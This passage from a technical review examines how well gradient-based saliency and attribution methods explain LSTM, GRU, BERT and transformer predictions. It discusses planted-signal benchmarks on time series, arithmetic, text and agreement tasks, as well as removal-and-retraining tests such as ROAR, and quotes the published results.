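Ismail and colleagues traced this to the mixing of time and features in one input. Saliency maps highlighted the informative cells when an ordinary image network received the same grid, and when a convolutional sequence network received the values one at a time. The maps became harder to read with two or more features per step. The researchers proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which scores steps and features separately, but did not establish the mathematical cause of the problem.

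For recurrent networks, the chain rule suggests part of the answer. In the simple network from the first section, the gradient for feature $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,t}} = u_t^\top V_i, \qquad u_t^\top = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_t}\,\mathrm{diag}(1-h_t^2)$$

where $V_i$ is the column of input weights for that feature. The vector $u_t$ contains the whole product of Jacobians and is the same for every feature at step $t$. The weights $V_i$ are the same at every step. With one hidden unit, the saliency is simply $|u_t|\,|V_i|$, a profile over time multiplied by a profile over features. Such a map can show a single rectangular block. It can't show a signal that moves from one group of features to another, because a feature with large weights keeps them during the steps when it is only noise. More hidden units and the gates of an LSTM relax this limit without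 removing the shared factor.

Vanishing saliency acts on $u_t$, so it lowers the saliency of all the features at an early step together. Confusion among features within a step is a separate error, and a map can contain both.

The finding that methods get the time steps right does not necessarily contradict the 2019 result. It is an overall finding, and only the plain LSTM in the benchmark has to send its gradient back through every step in between. The benchmark's sequences were also half as long, and none of its ten arrangements put a fixed block at the very beginning, where the 2019 LSTM had failed to learn. The accuracy rule also excludes the LSTMs that couldn't carry the signal to the end. The rule is right, since a map of a network that has learned nothing can't be tested against the signal, but the LSTMs that pass it may well be the ones whose gradients faded least.

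The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers noticed some of these problems. One doubted that gradient methods should be expected to work on LSTMs, given the vanishing gradient, and objected that most of the data sets were really images with one axis renamed time. Another wanted a theory of why LSTMs are harder to interpret than other networks. The published benchmark includes backgrounds with real dependence between time steps, but in most of its data sets the signal is still a constant added to a patch of the grid. The meta-reviewer accepted that the results might not carry over to real data and found the benchmark appealing as a kind of "unit test".

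### Signals that depend on the order of the steps

A network can detect a constant shift by averaging the values, without using their order. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues criticised the 2020 data for this reason in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022). They also objected to the assumption that a network uses all of the planted signal and nothing outside it.

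In their replacement, each sample has six features and 500 steps, with a slow sine wave in every feature. Two randomly chosen features also contain a burst of a faster wave, 100 steps long and starting at a random time. The network has to decide whether the frequencies of the two bursts add up to at least 60. Some of the other features contain square waves as distractions. The network can't solve this by averaging the values, because the answer depends on how quickly they rise and fall in both bursts.

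Turbé and colleagues didn't score the maps against the planted bursts. They replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with random values and recorded how much of the predicted class's probability was lost. To keep the altered samples from being unfamiliar, they had trained the networks on samples with up to 80% of the values replaced in the same way. The scores below are areas under the resulting curves, so a higher score means that the probability fell sooner:

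| Network | Test accuracy | Integrated gradients | Shapley value sampling | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 94.2% | 0.480 | 0.554 | 0.302 |
| Convolutional network | 95.8% | 0.659 | 0.757 | 0.312 |
| Transformer | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling adds the inputs to a baseline one by one in random orders and averages the change in output that each input makes. It takes far more computation than integrated gradients and uses no derivatives.

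All three networks solved the task about equally well, so a failure to learn can't explain the BiLSTM's low scores. Both methods beat the random order on the BiLSTM, unlike the methods in the 2020 benchmark on the LSTM, but integrated gradients gained only 0.18, against 0.52 on the transformer. As before, the attributions may be worse for the BiLSTM, or the BiLSTM may rely on more inputs. Hao could settle this for the hand-built counter network by calculating the best possible order of removal, but nobody knows what the best order would score for a trained BiLSTM on 3,000 inputs.

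Turbé and colleagues tested six methods, but not plain gradient saliency. They averaged their scores over all burst positions, so the published results don't show whether early bursts get less credit than late ones with the same effect on the output. Their data could show this, because they placed the bursts at random and knew where each one was.

### Criticism of the tests themselves

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found a further problem with removing many inputs at once. Suppose one input raises the probability of a class by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. A good map ranks both highly, but removing them together changes nothing, so the map appears to have failed. A worse map that lists only inputs with small positive effects can get a better result. They suggest removing the inputs one at a time and adding up the size of every change:

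$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \rVert_1$$

where $F$ gives the class probabilities and $x_k$ is the input after $k$ removals. The two changes of 0.3 in the example then add up instead of cancelling.

Ranking the same attributions by size instead of by signed score can change the result of a removal test considerably. In a test on hospital records, Jang and colleagues removed the 10% of values that integrated gradients ranked highest. When they ranked values by the size of the score, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with 85.5% when they used the signed score. By the cumulative measure, the ranking by size was better, and it also beat three newer methods that had looked competitive on the usual test. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could inflate the cumulative measure by alternating positive and negative inputs.

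Gradient saliency keeps only the size of the derivative, so this kind of cancellation could make it look worse than it is. The problem should be small in the 2019 blocks because, with a shift of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, about 84% of the values in a block have the sign that points to the correct class.

Jang and colleagues also repeat the basic objection to planted data, that nothing guarantees the network uses the part of the series where the experimenter put the signal. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes the common defence, that a network with high accuracy must rely on the signal if nothing else separates the classes. Reading the middle block as a miss depends on this reasoning, which supports the conclusion that the network used something in the block, but not that it used every value there. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependence on single values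 by scoring whole segments of a series, replacing each with a straight line between its ends. This suits a redundant signal better, though a straight line in the middle of a noisy series may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

Newer scores at least avoid the arbitrary scale of the 2019 measures. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) use each saliency value in turn as a threshold, calculate precision and recall against the planted signal, and take the area under the precision-recall curve. They then rescale this area so that a random map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Only the order of the saliency values matters, so a faint map still scores 1 if it ranks every planted point above all the others.

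Baer's package generates such data automatically by adding a localised pattern to a background and recording where the pattern is. Baer warns that the background can accidentally reveal the class if its statistics differ between classes. This could happen in the package's own example, where one class contains a single positive pulse and the other a wave that swings equally above and below zero. The example standardises the series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it standardises each series separately, the pulse raises the mean of its series, so subtracting the mean pushes the rest of that series below zero, while the background in the other class stays centred on zero. A network could then tell the classes apart from the background alone, and a saliency map that correctly highlighted the background would be scored as wrong.

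## Planted signals in arithmetic and text

In arithmetic and text tasks, an experimenter can put all the evidence for the answer into one or two inputs, so a network that answers correctly must use them. A block of noisy values spreads the evidence so widely that an accurate network can ignore most of it. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, so the correct score for each number follows from the arithmetic.

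### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Each step of the sequence has two entries, one of which is always zero. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the number is in the top entry. At every other step it is in the bottom entry, and the network has to ignore it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdots & 0 & n_a & 0 & \cdots & 0 & n_b & 0 & \cdots & 0\\ n_1 & \cdots & n_{a-1} & 0 & n_{a+1} & \cdots & n_{b-1} & 0 & n_{b+1} & \cdots & n_T \end{pmatrix}$$

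The correct output is $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. All the numbers have absolute values between 0.5 and 1. They can be positive or negative in the addition task but are always positive in the subtraction task. An LSTM with a single memory cell can solve either task. Arras and colleagues trained 50 such networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 and 14 steps, where the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001.

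They then measured how closely the scores at steps $a$ and $b$ followed the two numbers, and what share of the total score went to those steps. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Addition: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 99.960, 99.954 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, no score to gates | 99.995, 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
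| Occlusion | 99.990, 99.990 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997, 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |

Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's state into a part that comes from one chosen input and a part from the rest. Three other LRP variants, which pass some of the score to the gates, did badly on both tasks.

Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the LSTM uses its gates to keep track of which came first. Only gradient×input and the LRP variant that assigns no relevance to the gates passed both the addition and subtraction tests. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were saturated.

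Occlusion assigned almost three quarters of its score to numbers that don't matter. The earlier explanation, that the LSTM was never trained on a sequence missing one of its two relevant numbers, doesn't cover steps with irrelevant numbers, but blanking any step leaves two zeros, which never occurred in training either. In the subtraction task the irrelevant numbers are always positive, so the LSTM may have come to rely on a positive number being there at most steps.

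### Why the plain gradient fails at addition

Arras and colleagues left plain gradient saliency out of their results because it performed poorly. A small case shows why. Suppose a network has learned to add up the top row and ignore the bottom row, and the sequence has three steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bottom entry | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
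| Gradient×input | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output is 0.3. Its derivative with respect to each top entry is 1, whatever number is there, so gradient saliency can't reflect the sizes of the numbers. The derivative is also 1 at step 2, where the top entry is zero, because a small number placed there would be added too. In a sequence of 13 steps, the two steps that matter would get only 2/13 of the total saliency, or 15%. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes both problems.

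The gradient has not faded here. It gives a correct account of the network's sensitivity, but Arras and colleagues were testing for contribution.

The arithmetic tests provide little evidence about whether gradients fade over long distances. Even if each step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the first of 14 inputs would keep 25% of its gradient. The task also prevents the gradient from fading away in any LSTM that can add. Raising $n_a$ from 0.5 to 1 must raise the output by 0.5 wherever $n_a$ appears in the sequence, so the average gradient with respect to $n_a$ over that range must be close to 1.

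In a follow-up chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) report that the LRP variant that succeeded with one memory cell did worse on the same arithmetic as they added more cells. They suggest that the gates of the larger LSTMs also store the numbers. If so, a method that gives the gates no score would miss part of the numbers' contribution.

The chapter gives an example of this from a simple game in which an agent collects coins that count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM trained to predict the final reward used the moneybag to open the input gate of its coin counter, much as the *a*'s open a gate in Hao's hand-built counter network. The LRP variant that had done best at arithmetic gave the moneybag no score, while two variants that pass some score to the gates detected it.

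### Tokens that decide the label

Bastings and colleagues planted their signals in real text. They used film reviews from SST2, with about 20 tokens per text, and IMDB, with about ten times as many. They also used Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled each copy by one of three rules. Under the single-token rule, the token #0 or #1 gives the label. Under the token-in-context rule, #0 or #1 gives the label only if a third token is also present. Under the ordered-pair rule, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

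Test accuracy shows that the networks relied on the planted tokens. The LSTMs trained on the planted copies scored at least 99.8% on every test set of only planted texts, while LSTMs trained on the original texts scored 50% on the same sets. Training on the planted copies barely affected accuracy on ordinary texts.

The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted. Precision covers the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules. A random ranking scores at most 0.10.

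| Data and rule | LSTM: L2 norm | LSTM: mean | LSTM: gradient×input | LSTM: integrated gradients | BERT: L2 norm | BERT: mean | BERT: gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| SST2, context | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| SST2, ordered | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| IMDB, single | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
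| IMDB, context | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity, single | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The L1 norm gave almost the same results as the L2 norm, except for the single token in the toxicity data, where the LSTM's precision was 0.29 with L1 and 0.37 with L2. The mean did poorly in nearly every test, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Gradient×input beat the norm in seven of the nine LSTM tests, but the norm did better in all nine BERT tests. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy.

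The precision of integrated gradients depended on the baseline. Replacing zeros with the embedding for unknown words raised precision for the LSTM from 0.72 to 0.87 on the context rule in SST2, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.71 on the same rule in the toxicity data. Using 1,000 points on the integration path instead of 100 made almost no difference. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little.

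Low precision can mean that a planted token ranks just below the top or far down the list. For the single token in the toxicity data, the L2 norm had a precision of only 0.37, but the token's average rank was 2, so it usually came just behind another word. With gradient×input on the context rule in IMDB, finding both tokens required going 212 places down the ranking on average, compared with 161 for a random ranking. Gradient×input is signed, so a token with a strongly negative score goes to the bottom of the list, even if the network depends on it.

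### Does the LSTM use both tokens?

On the two-token rules, the L2 norm scored about 0.5 for the LSTM, as if the norm usually identified one token and missed the other. That would be a fault only if the LSTM used both. A network could classify every planted text correctly by detecting #0 or #1 and ignoring the context token or, for the ordered tokens, by detecting which came first and ignoring the second. So neither accuracy check proves that the LSTM used both tokens.

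Bastings and colleagues discouraged the model from relying on one token alone by putting lone tokens into some of the ordinary training texts without changing the label. Gradient×input also ranked both ordered tokens at the top in most SST2 texts, which would be surprising if one of them had no effect. The L2 norm probably missed tokens the LSTM used, but replacing the second token and checking whether the output changed would have settled this.

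The results are broken down by data set and rule, so they don't directly measure position bias. For the single token planted in IMDB, though, both the L2 norm and gradient×input ranked the token first practically every time, wherever it stood. A random ranking placed it 120th on average, which implies texts of about 240 tokens, so even over that length any fading was almost always too weak to push the token below another word.

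However, this LSTM reads in both directions and has an attention layer over its hidden states, so the gradient has a short path to every token. The attention network in the block experiments also had the most even maps. We therefore can't infer from the IMDB result what happens when the gradient has to travel back through 200 steps.

### Documents spliced from different classes

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used real words as the signal. They shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify the result. If the network classified the mixture as a post about electronics, for example, the highest-scoring word should come from a sentence in an electronics post. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, which have two classes, and posts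 from 20 newsgroups.

A second test used English grammar. A network read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was right, the highest-scoring word should be the subject.

Poerner and colleagues tested LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler gated network without a separate cell state, as well as a convolutional network on the spliced documents. The recurrent networks read the documents in both directions but the sentences only from left to right. The scores are the share of cases in which the top word was a correct one:

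| Method | Yelp: GRU | Yelp: LSTM | Newsgroups: GRU | Newsgroups: LSTM | Newsgroups: convolutional | Subject: GRU | Subject: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Gradient×input | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
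| LRP, no score to gates | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Last word | | | | | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On the newsgroup LSTM, gradient saliency was hardly better than picking a word at random. The LSTM was evidently using words from the right sentences, since LRP picked a word from those sentences 79% of the time in the same network.

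Poerner and colleagues attribute the L2 norm's poor results to its lack of a sign, which means it gives high scores to words that count against the predicted class as well as to words that support it. This can't be the whole reason, because the norm also has no sign in the convolutional network, where it scored 0.79, and the two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary posts.

Fading could explain the gap, because the convolutional network's maximum pooling gives the gradient a short path, while the recurrent networks send it back through the document. Saturation could also explain it. Poerner and colleagues point out that a GRU's hidden values stay between −1 and 1, where tanh is roughly linear, while an LSTM's cell state can grow well beyond that range. They therefore expected integrated gradients to help the LSTM, but with 50 points on the path its score rose only from 0.59 to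 0.60. They suspect they needed more points, which is true of the latch discussed earlier. They did not report how often each method succeeded at the beginning, middle and end of a document, which might have separated fading from saturation.

### How far is the subject from the verb?

In the grammar test, picking the last word before the verb gives the right answer 66% of the time, because that word is usually the subject. Gradient saliency scored below 66% on both networks. In one printed example, "few if any events in history [are]", the L2 norm of the integrated gradients was highest for "history", which is next to the verb but is neither the subject nor plural.

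The scores aren't broken down by distance, but the last-word baseline lets us calculate a minimum for distant subjects. Gradient×input found the subject in 73% of the LSTM's sentences. If it found every subject next to the verb, it found only 7 of the other 34 per 100 sentences, or about a fifth, and it found more of those if it missed any of the adjacent ones. LRP and occlusion, at 86%, found at least 59% of the distant subjects. The test therefore can't show how quickly gradient×input gets worse with distance, and its respectable overall score depends heavily on short sentences and simple subjects.

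A saliency map can be right even when its top word isn't the subject. "Few" also indicates that the verb will be plural, as Poerner and colleagues note, so the map for a network that relied on "few" should rank it first. They also scored the sentences where the LSTM got the verb wrong. There, the top word should be a noun with the number the LSTM had wrongly predicted. It was in 46% of cases for gradient×input and 19% for gradient saliency, compared with 25% for always picking the last word.

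### The same test on larger language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, repeated the agreement test on language models trained on Wikipedia text, including a three-layer LSTM. They replaced the final layer with one that predicts only the number of the next verb or the gender of the next pronoun. An explanation passes if the noun with the highest score matches the predicted number or gender. They used gradient×input as their basic method because the vector norm did much worse in preliminary tests. They also tested it with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

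| Network and method | Number: constructed sentences | Number: newspaper sentences | Gender: constructed sentences | Gender: whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient×input | 0.304 | 0.452 | 0.403 | 0.288 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.950 | 0.780 | 0.984 | 0.799 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.881 | 0.585 |
| Transformer, gradient×input | 0.723 | 0.551 | 0.781 | 0.674 |
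| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.895 | 0.842 | 0.994 | 0.956 |

The LSTM's best score was well below the transformer's on whole documents, where the matching noun can be hundreds of words back. Ding and Koehn conjecture that the LSTM's gradient fades over that distance, which the transformer avoids through its direct connections between words. This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. With SmoothGrad, the LSTM's score is 0.185 lower on the documents than on the constructed gender sentences. In the number test, where no text is longer than a sentence, its score is still 0.170 lower on newspaper sentences than on constructed ones. The LSTM's explanations therefore seem to be worse on real text, whether or not it is long.

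Fading also can't account for the LSTM's results with gradient×input, which were below 0.5 on all four data sets. Because the scores are signed, a matching noun with a positive score ranks above a non-matching noun with a negative one, however small the scores are. If fading reduced both scores to noise, the explanation would still pass about half the time on the constructed sentences, which have one noun of each kind. A rate of 0.304 means the signs were often wrong.

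Gradient×input also wasn't simply favouring the nearest noun. In the constructed number sentences, always choosing the nearest noun would pass 14% of the time when the LSTM predicted the right number and 86% when it predicted the wrong one. Gradient×input passed 37% and 21% of the time, respectively.

Saturation is a more likely cause. Past a peak, the slope is negative even though the input has raised the output overall, as with the function $3x - 2x^2$ from the discussion of the impossibility theorems. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both use gradients at more than one point, did far better on this LSTM.

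Gradient×input worked reasonably well on Poerner and colleagues' single-layer LSTM with 50 hidden units. Ding and Koehn warn that results from small models may not carry over to large ones, and that even removing a layer can change the scores considerably.

### Why gradients do better here than on the time series

In the 2020 time-series benchmark, no method clearly beat a random ranking on the LSTM, while in the IMDB reviews the gradient found one planted token among about 240. The two tests differ in several ways, most obviously in the strength of the signal. A planted token decides the label alone, so a saliency map only has to rank it first, whereas the benchmark's large blocks spread the evidence over hundreds of values.

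Distance matters too, but most of the successful experiments don't test it, because the arithmetic sequences have at most 14 steps, most subjects are next to their verbs, and the LSTM that read the long reviews had an attention layer. Making an LSTM bidirectional isn't enough by itself, since the newsgroup LSTM was bidirectional and its gradient saliency was still close to chance.

The choice of gradient variant can matter as much as the choice of network. On that newsgroup LSTM, changing from the L2 norm to gradient×input raised the score from 0.25 to 0.59. We shouldn't expect the same gain on the time series. In the arithmetic task, multiplying by the input removes the false scores at irrelevant steps because the top entries there are exactly zero. In the 2019 blocks, the values inside the block are on average only about 1.5 times as large as the noise outside, so multiplying by the input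 changes the map much less.

None of these tests on recurrent networks compares equally important inputs at different positions. Kamp and colleagues made this comparison for transformers trained to recognise statements about causes. They built each text from three sentences and used all six possible orders, so the strongest causal phrase appeared equally often in the first, second and last sentence. For BERT, the top-ranked words came slightly more often from the last sentence, though this could reflect a bias in BERT itself.

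An experimenter could use a planted token to separate a recurrent network's position bias from bias in the saliency explanation. They would move the token through the text one position at a time, swap #0 for #1 at each position, and record both the change in the output and the token's saliency. If the saliency fell towards the beginning of the text while the change in the output stayed the same, the explanation would be biased. If both fell, the network would be relying less on early tokens.

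## Removing inputs from networks trained on real data

Real data such as brain scans and film reviews have no planted signal to compare a saliency map with, so researchers usually use a removal test like the one in the 2020 time-series benchmark. They replace the inputs the map ranks highest with zeros or another neutral value, first the top tenth, then the top fifth and so on, and check whether accuracy falls faster than when they replace randomly chosen inputs.

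This test has two faults. A sample with many blanks is unlike the training data, so the network may fail on it whichever inputs are missing. Removing one of two redundant inputs, such as "awful" or "terrible" in the review from the first section, may also have little effect because the network can still use the other.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much removing pixels harms a network's accuracy apart from the information lost. Their image network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network, trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify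 the photographs, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The experimenter removes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test samples, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients identified important inputs less well than random selection on all three photograph datasets they tried. Both methods had appeared to work when they skipped the retraining.

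However, accuracy after retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not which inputs the original network used. Suppose an LSTM ignores the first half of every review. A faithful map then has high scores only in the second half. If we remove the high-scoring words and retrain, the new LSTM may learn to predict the label from the first half, and its accuracy stays high. The faithful map fails the test because the new network uses words that the old one ignored.

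Hooker and colleagues saw this problem in models that explicitly select features, and advised masking the ignored inputs before retraining. They thought deep networks didn't need this precaution. A recurrent network that ignores early inputs seems to need it, but we could apply it only if we already knew which inputs the network ignores.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved with a small example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can also score well without containing any information about the network. In the example, the label depends only on the first of two pixels, but which pixel the map ranks higher depends on the model. Replacing every map with one that always ranks the first pixel higher erases all the information about the model, yet improves the score.

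Blurring the saliency maps also improved the ROAR score on real photographs, in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues traced this to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 28% when a random rectangle covering half the picture was removed, and 71% when the same number of scattered pixels was removed.

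This matters for time series because a map that fades towards the beginning gives its highest values to a continuous stretch of steps at the end. Neighbouring readings are often similar, so removing scattered steps leaves near-copies of the missing values in place, while removing a continuous stretch does not. A fading map could therefore score better than random removal partly because the steps it ranks highest are next to each other. Song and colleagues tested only images, so applying their result to time series is an extrapolation.

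### Recomputing the scores at every step

The second fault remains after retraining. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a map ranks "great" highest and the experimenter masks it, a retrained network can still use "liked" to classify the review as positive. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the experimenter can't tell whether the map was wrong or the words were redundant.

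Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the top tenth of the words, retrains the network, computes new scores with it and masks the next tenth. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so that it is masked next. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative and interchangeable. Recursive ROAR matched the correct order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

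They summarised each curve in one number:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the result with every word masked}}$$

A score of 0% means no better than random removal, and a negative score means worse. They applied the test to a BiLSTM with an attention layer on eight tasks: film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital notes about anaemia and diabetes, pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other (SNLI), and three sets of questions about artificial stories (bAbI). All scores are percentages:

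| Task | Average length in words | Attention weights | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 181 | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 16 | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Anaemia | 2,267 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 2,207 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| bAbI-1 | 38 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
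| bAbI-2 | 96 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 308 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

The length of the text doesn't predict how well the gradient does. The gradient norm scored close to zero on the anaemia notes but 57.4 on the diabetes notes, which are about as long, and only 7.6 on the 20-word sentences of SST. Gradients fading over distance can't produce this pattern, and the attention layer should prevent most of that fading.

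On the film reviews, gradient×input and integrated gradients did far better than the gradient norm. That fits Poerner and colleagues' suspicion that the norm does worse because it has no sign. On SNLI, the order was reversed. Madsen and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend any method in general, and that methods need to be tested on each combination of network and task.

They also noticed that removal can reveal the correct label. The scores are computed for that label, so the test might mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A retrained network can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review, and its accuracy may rise. This can make a method look less faithful than it is and may account for some of the negative scores.

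Recursive ROAR trains a new network at every step, so it tests a type of network rather than one trained network. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this retraining by including masked inputs in the original fine-tuning. The experimenter can then mask words, recompute the scores and mask more words in the same model, while checking at each step that the masked text still resembles the training data. The paper also argues that occlusion is valid only for models trained this way. It deals with masked language models, but it seems possible to train an LSTM on partly masked inputs too.

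### A brain scan that ends with rest

Ismail and colleagues tested an LSTM by removing inputs from brain scans in the Human Connectome Project, a public collection. Each scan records activity in 360 regions of the cortex over time. They trained the LSTM on data from 566 people and tested it on data from another 183.

They first trained an LSTM to tell a gambling game from a reasoning task, using only the roughly 43 time steps when people were doing the task. Its saliency map was bright in the last few steps and faint before them. The LSTM might have needed only those last steps, or it might also have used earlier steps despite their low saliency, and the map alone can't show which.

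For a second experiment they paired the gambling game with a memory test, whose active periods were about equally long. Each sample had 38 steps of activity followed by 10 steps of rest. The rest period served as a control. Networks trained on the rest steps alone did no better than guessing, so those steps contained nothing that these networks could use to identify the task. (The blood-flow signal in a scanner lags behind brain activity by several seconds, so one might have expected some trace of the task in the first rest steps.)

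They then trained an LSTM on all 48 steps and did the same with a second network, an LSTM with input-cell attention. They ranked the readings by each network's saliency map and removed the top 10%:

| Network tested | Map used to choose the readings | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | its own | 2 points |
| LSTM | the second network's | 6 points |
| Second network | its own | 9.5 points |

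The rest period makes up only 21% of a sample, but it contained more than 70% of the readings that the LSTM's map ranked in the top 10%. A sample has 17,280 readings, so the top 10% contains 1,728, of which at most about 520 came from the task period. Removing these 1,728 readings left over 96% of the task readings in place, which would explain why the LSTM lost so little accuracy.

Comparing the 2-point and 9.5-point drops in accuracy is risky because they come from different networks. The second network might have relied on fewer readings, so that removing them lowered its accuracy more. Comparing the 2-point and 6-point drops is much better, since both come from removing the same number of readings from the same LSTM. If the readings ranked highest in its own map had been the ones it depended on most, removing a different selection shouldn't have lowered accuracy three times as much. So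 the LSTM depended on readings that were ranked too low in its map.

For this argument to hold, the second network's map only has to supply a set of readings whose removal does more harm. It doesn't have to be a good explanation of the LSTM, because the same set found by a lucky guess would support the argument equally well.

This result is the most direct evidence from real data that an LSTM's saliency map can miss what the LSTM uses, but several things could weaken it, including how the readings were removed. Ismail and colleagues don't state what value they put in place of the removed readings. If that value was unusual for an active brain, some of the 6 points could come from the LSTM reacting to strange inputs, while strange inputs during rest might do little harm. They also don't say whether they retrained the LSTM afterward. If they did, the 6 points would measure information lost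 from the data, as in ROAR.

They report no result for removing random readings from the task period. The second map probably removed about three times as many task readings as the LSTM's own map did, which alone might explain a threefold loss. In that case, the loss would not show that the second map chose more important brain regions. The LSTM's map would still have wrongly ranked rest readings above task readings that mattered more.

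Redundancy could also be a factor. Many brain regions are active together, so a map might rank single readings correctly, yet the set chosen from it might hold information that other readings also contain. But this wouldn't explain why most of the chosen readings came from the rest period.

The high scores during rest may still be accurate, because an input with no information about the task can change a network's output. The LSTM had to carry its state through ten steps of rest, and it may have responded to accidental patterns in those steps that it had learned from the training data. Removing such readings could correct some answers and make others wrong, with little effect on overall accuracy. Checking this would require recording the change in the output for each scan.

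A stricter version of the experiment would replace task readings with readings taken at the same steps from someone doing the other task. The LSTM would then receive only plausible values, and a change in its output would meet the definition of use. The same test could be run on the readings taken during rest, and both changes in output compared with the saliency scores.

### Deleting words and clauses from film reviews

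*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) compares LRP with squared gradients, summed for each word, on the BiLSTM that Li and colleagues had trained on film reviews. Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, by setting the words' embeddings to zero, and counted how often the BiLSTM still chose the correct sentiment class out of five.

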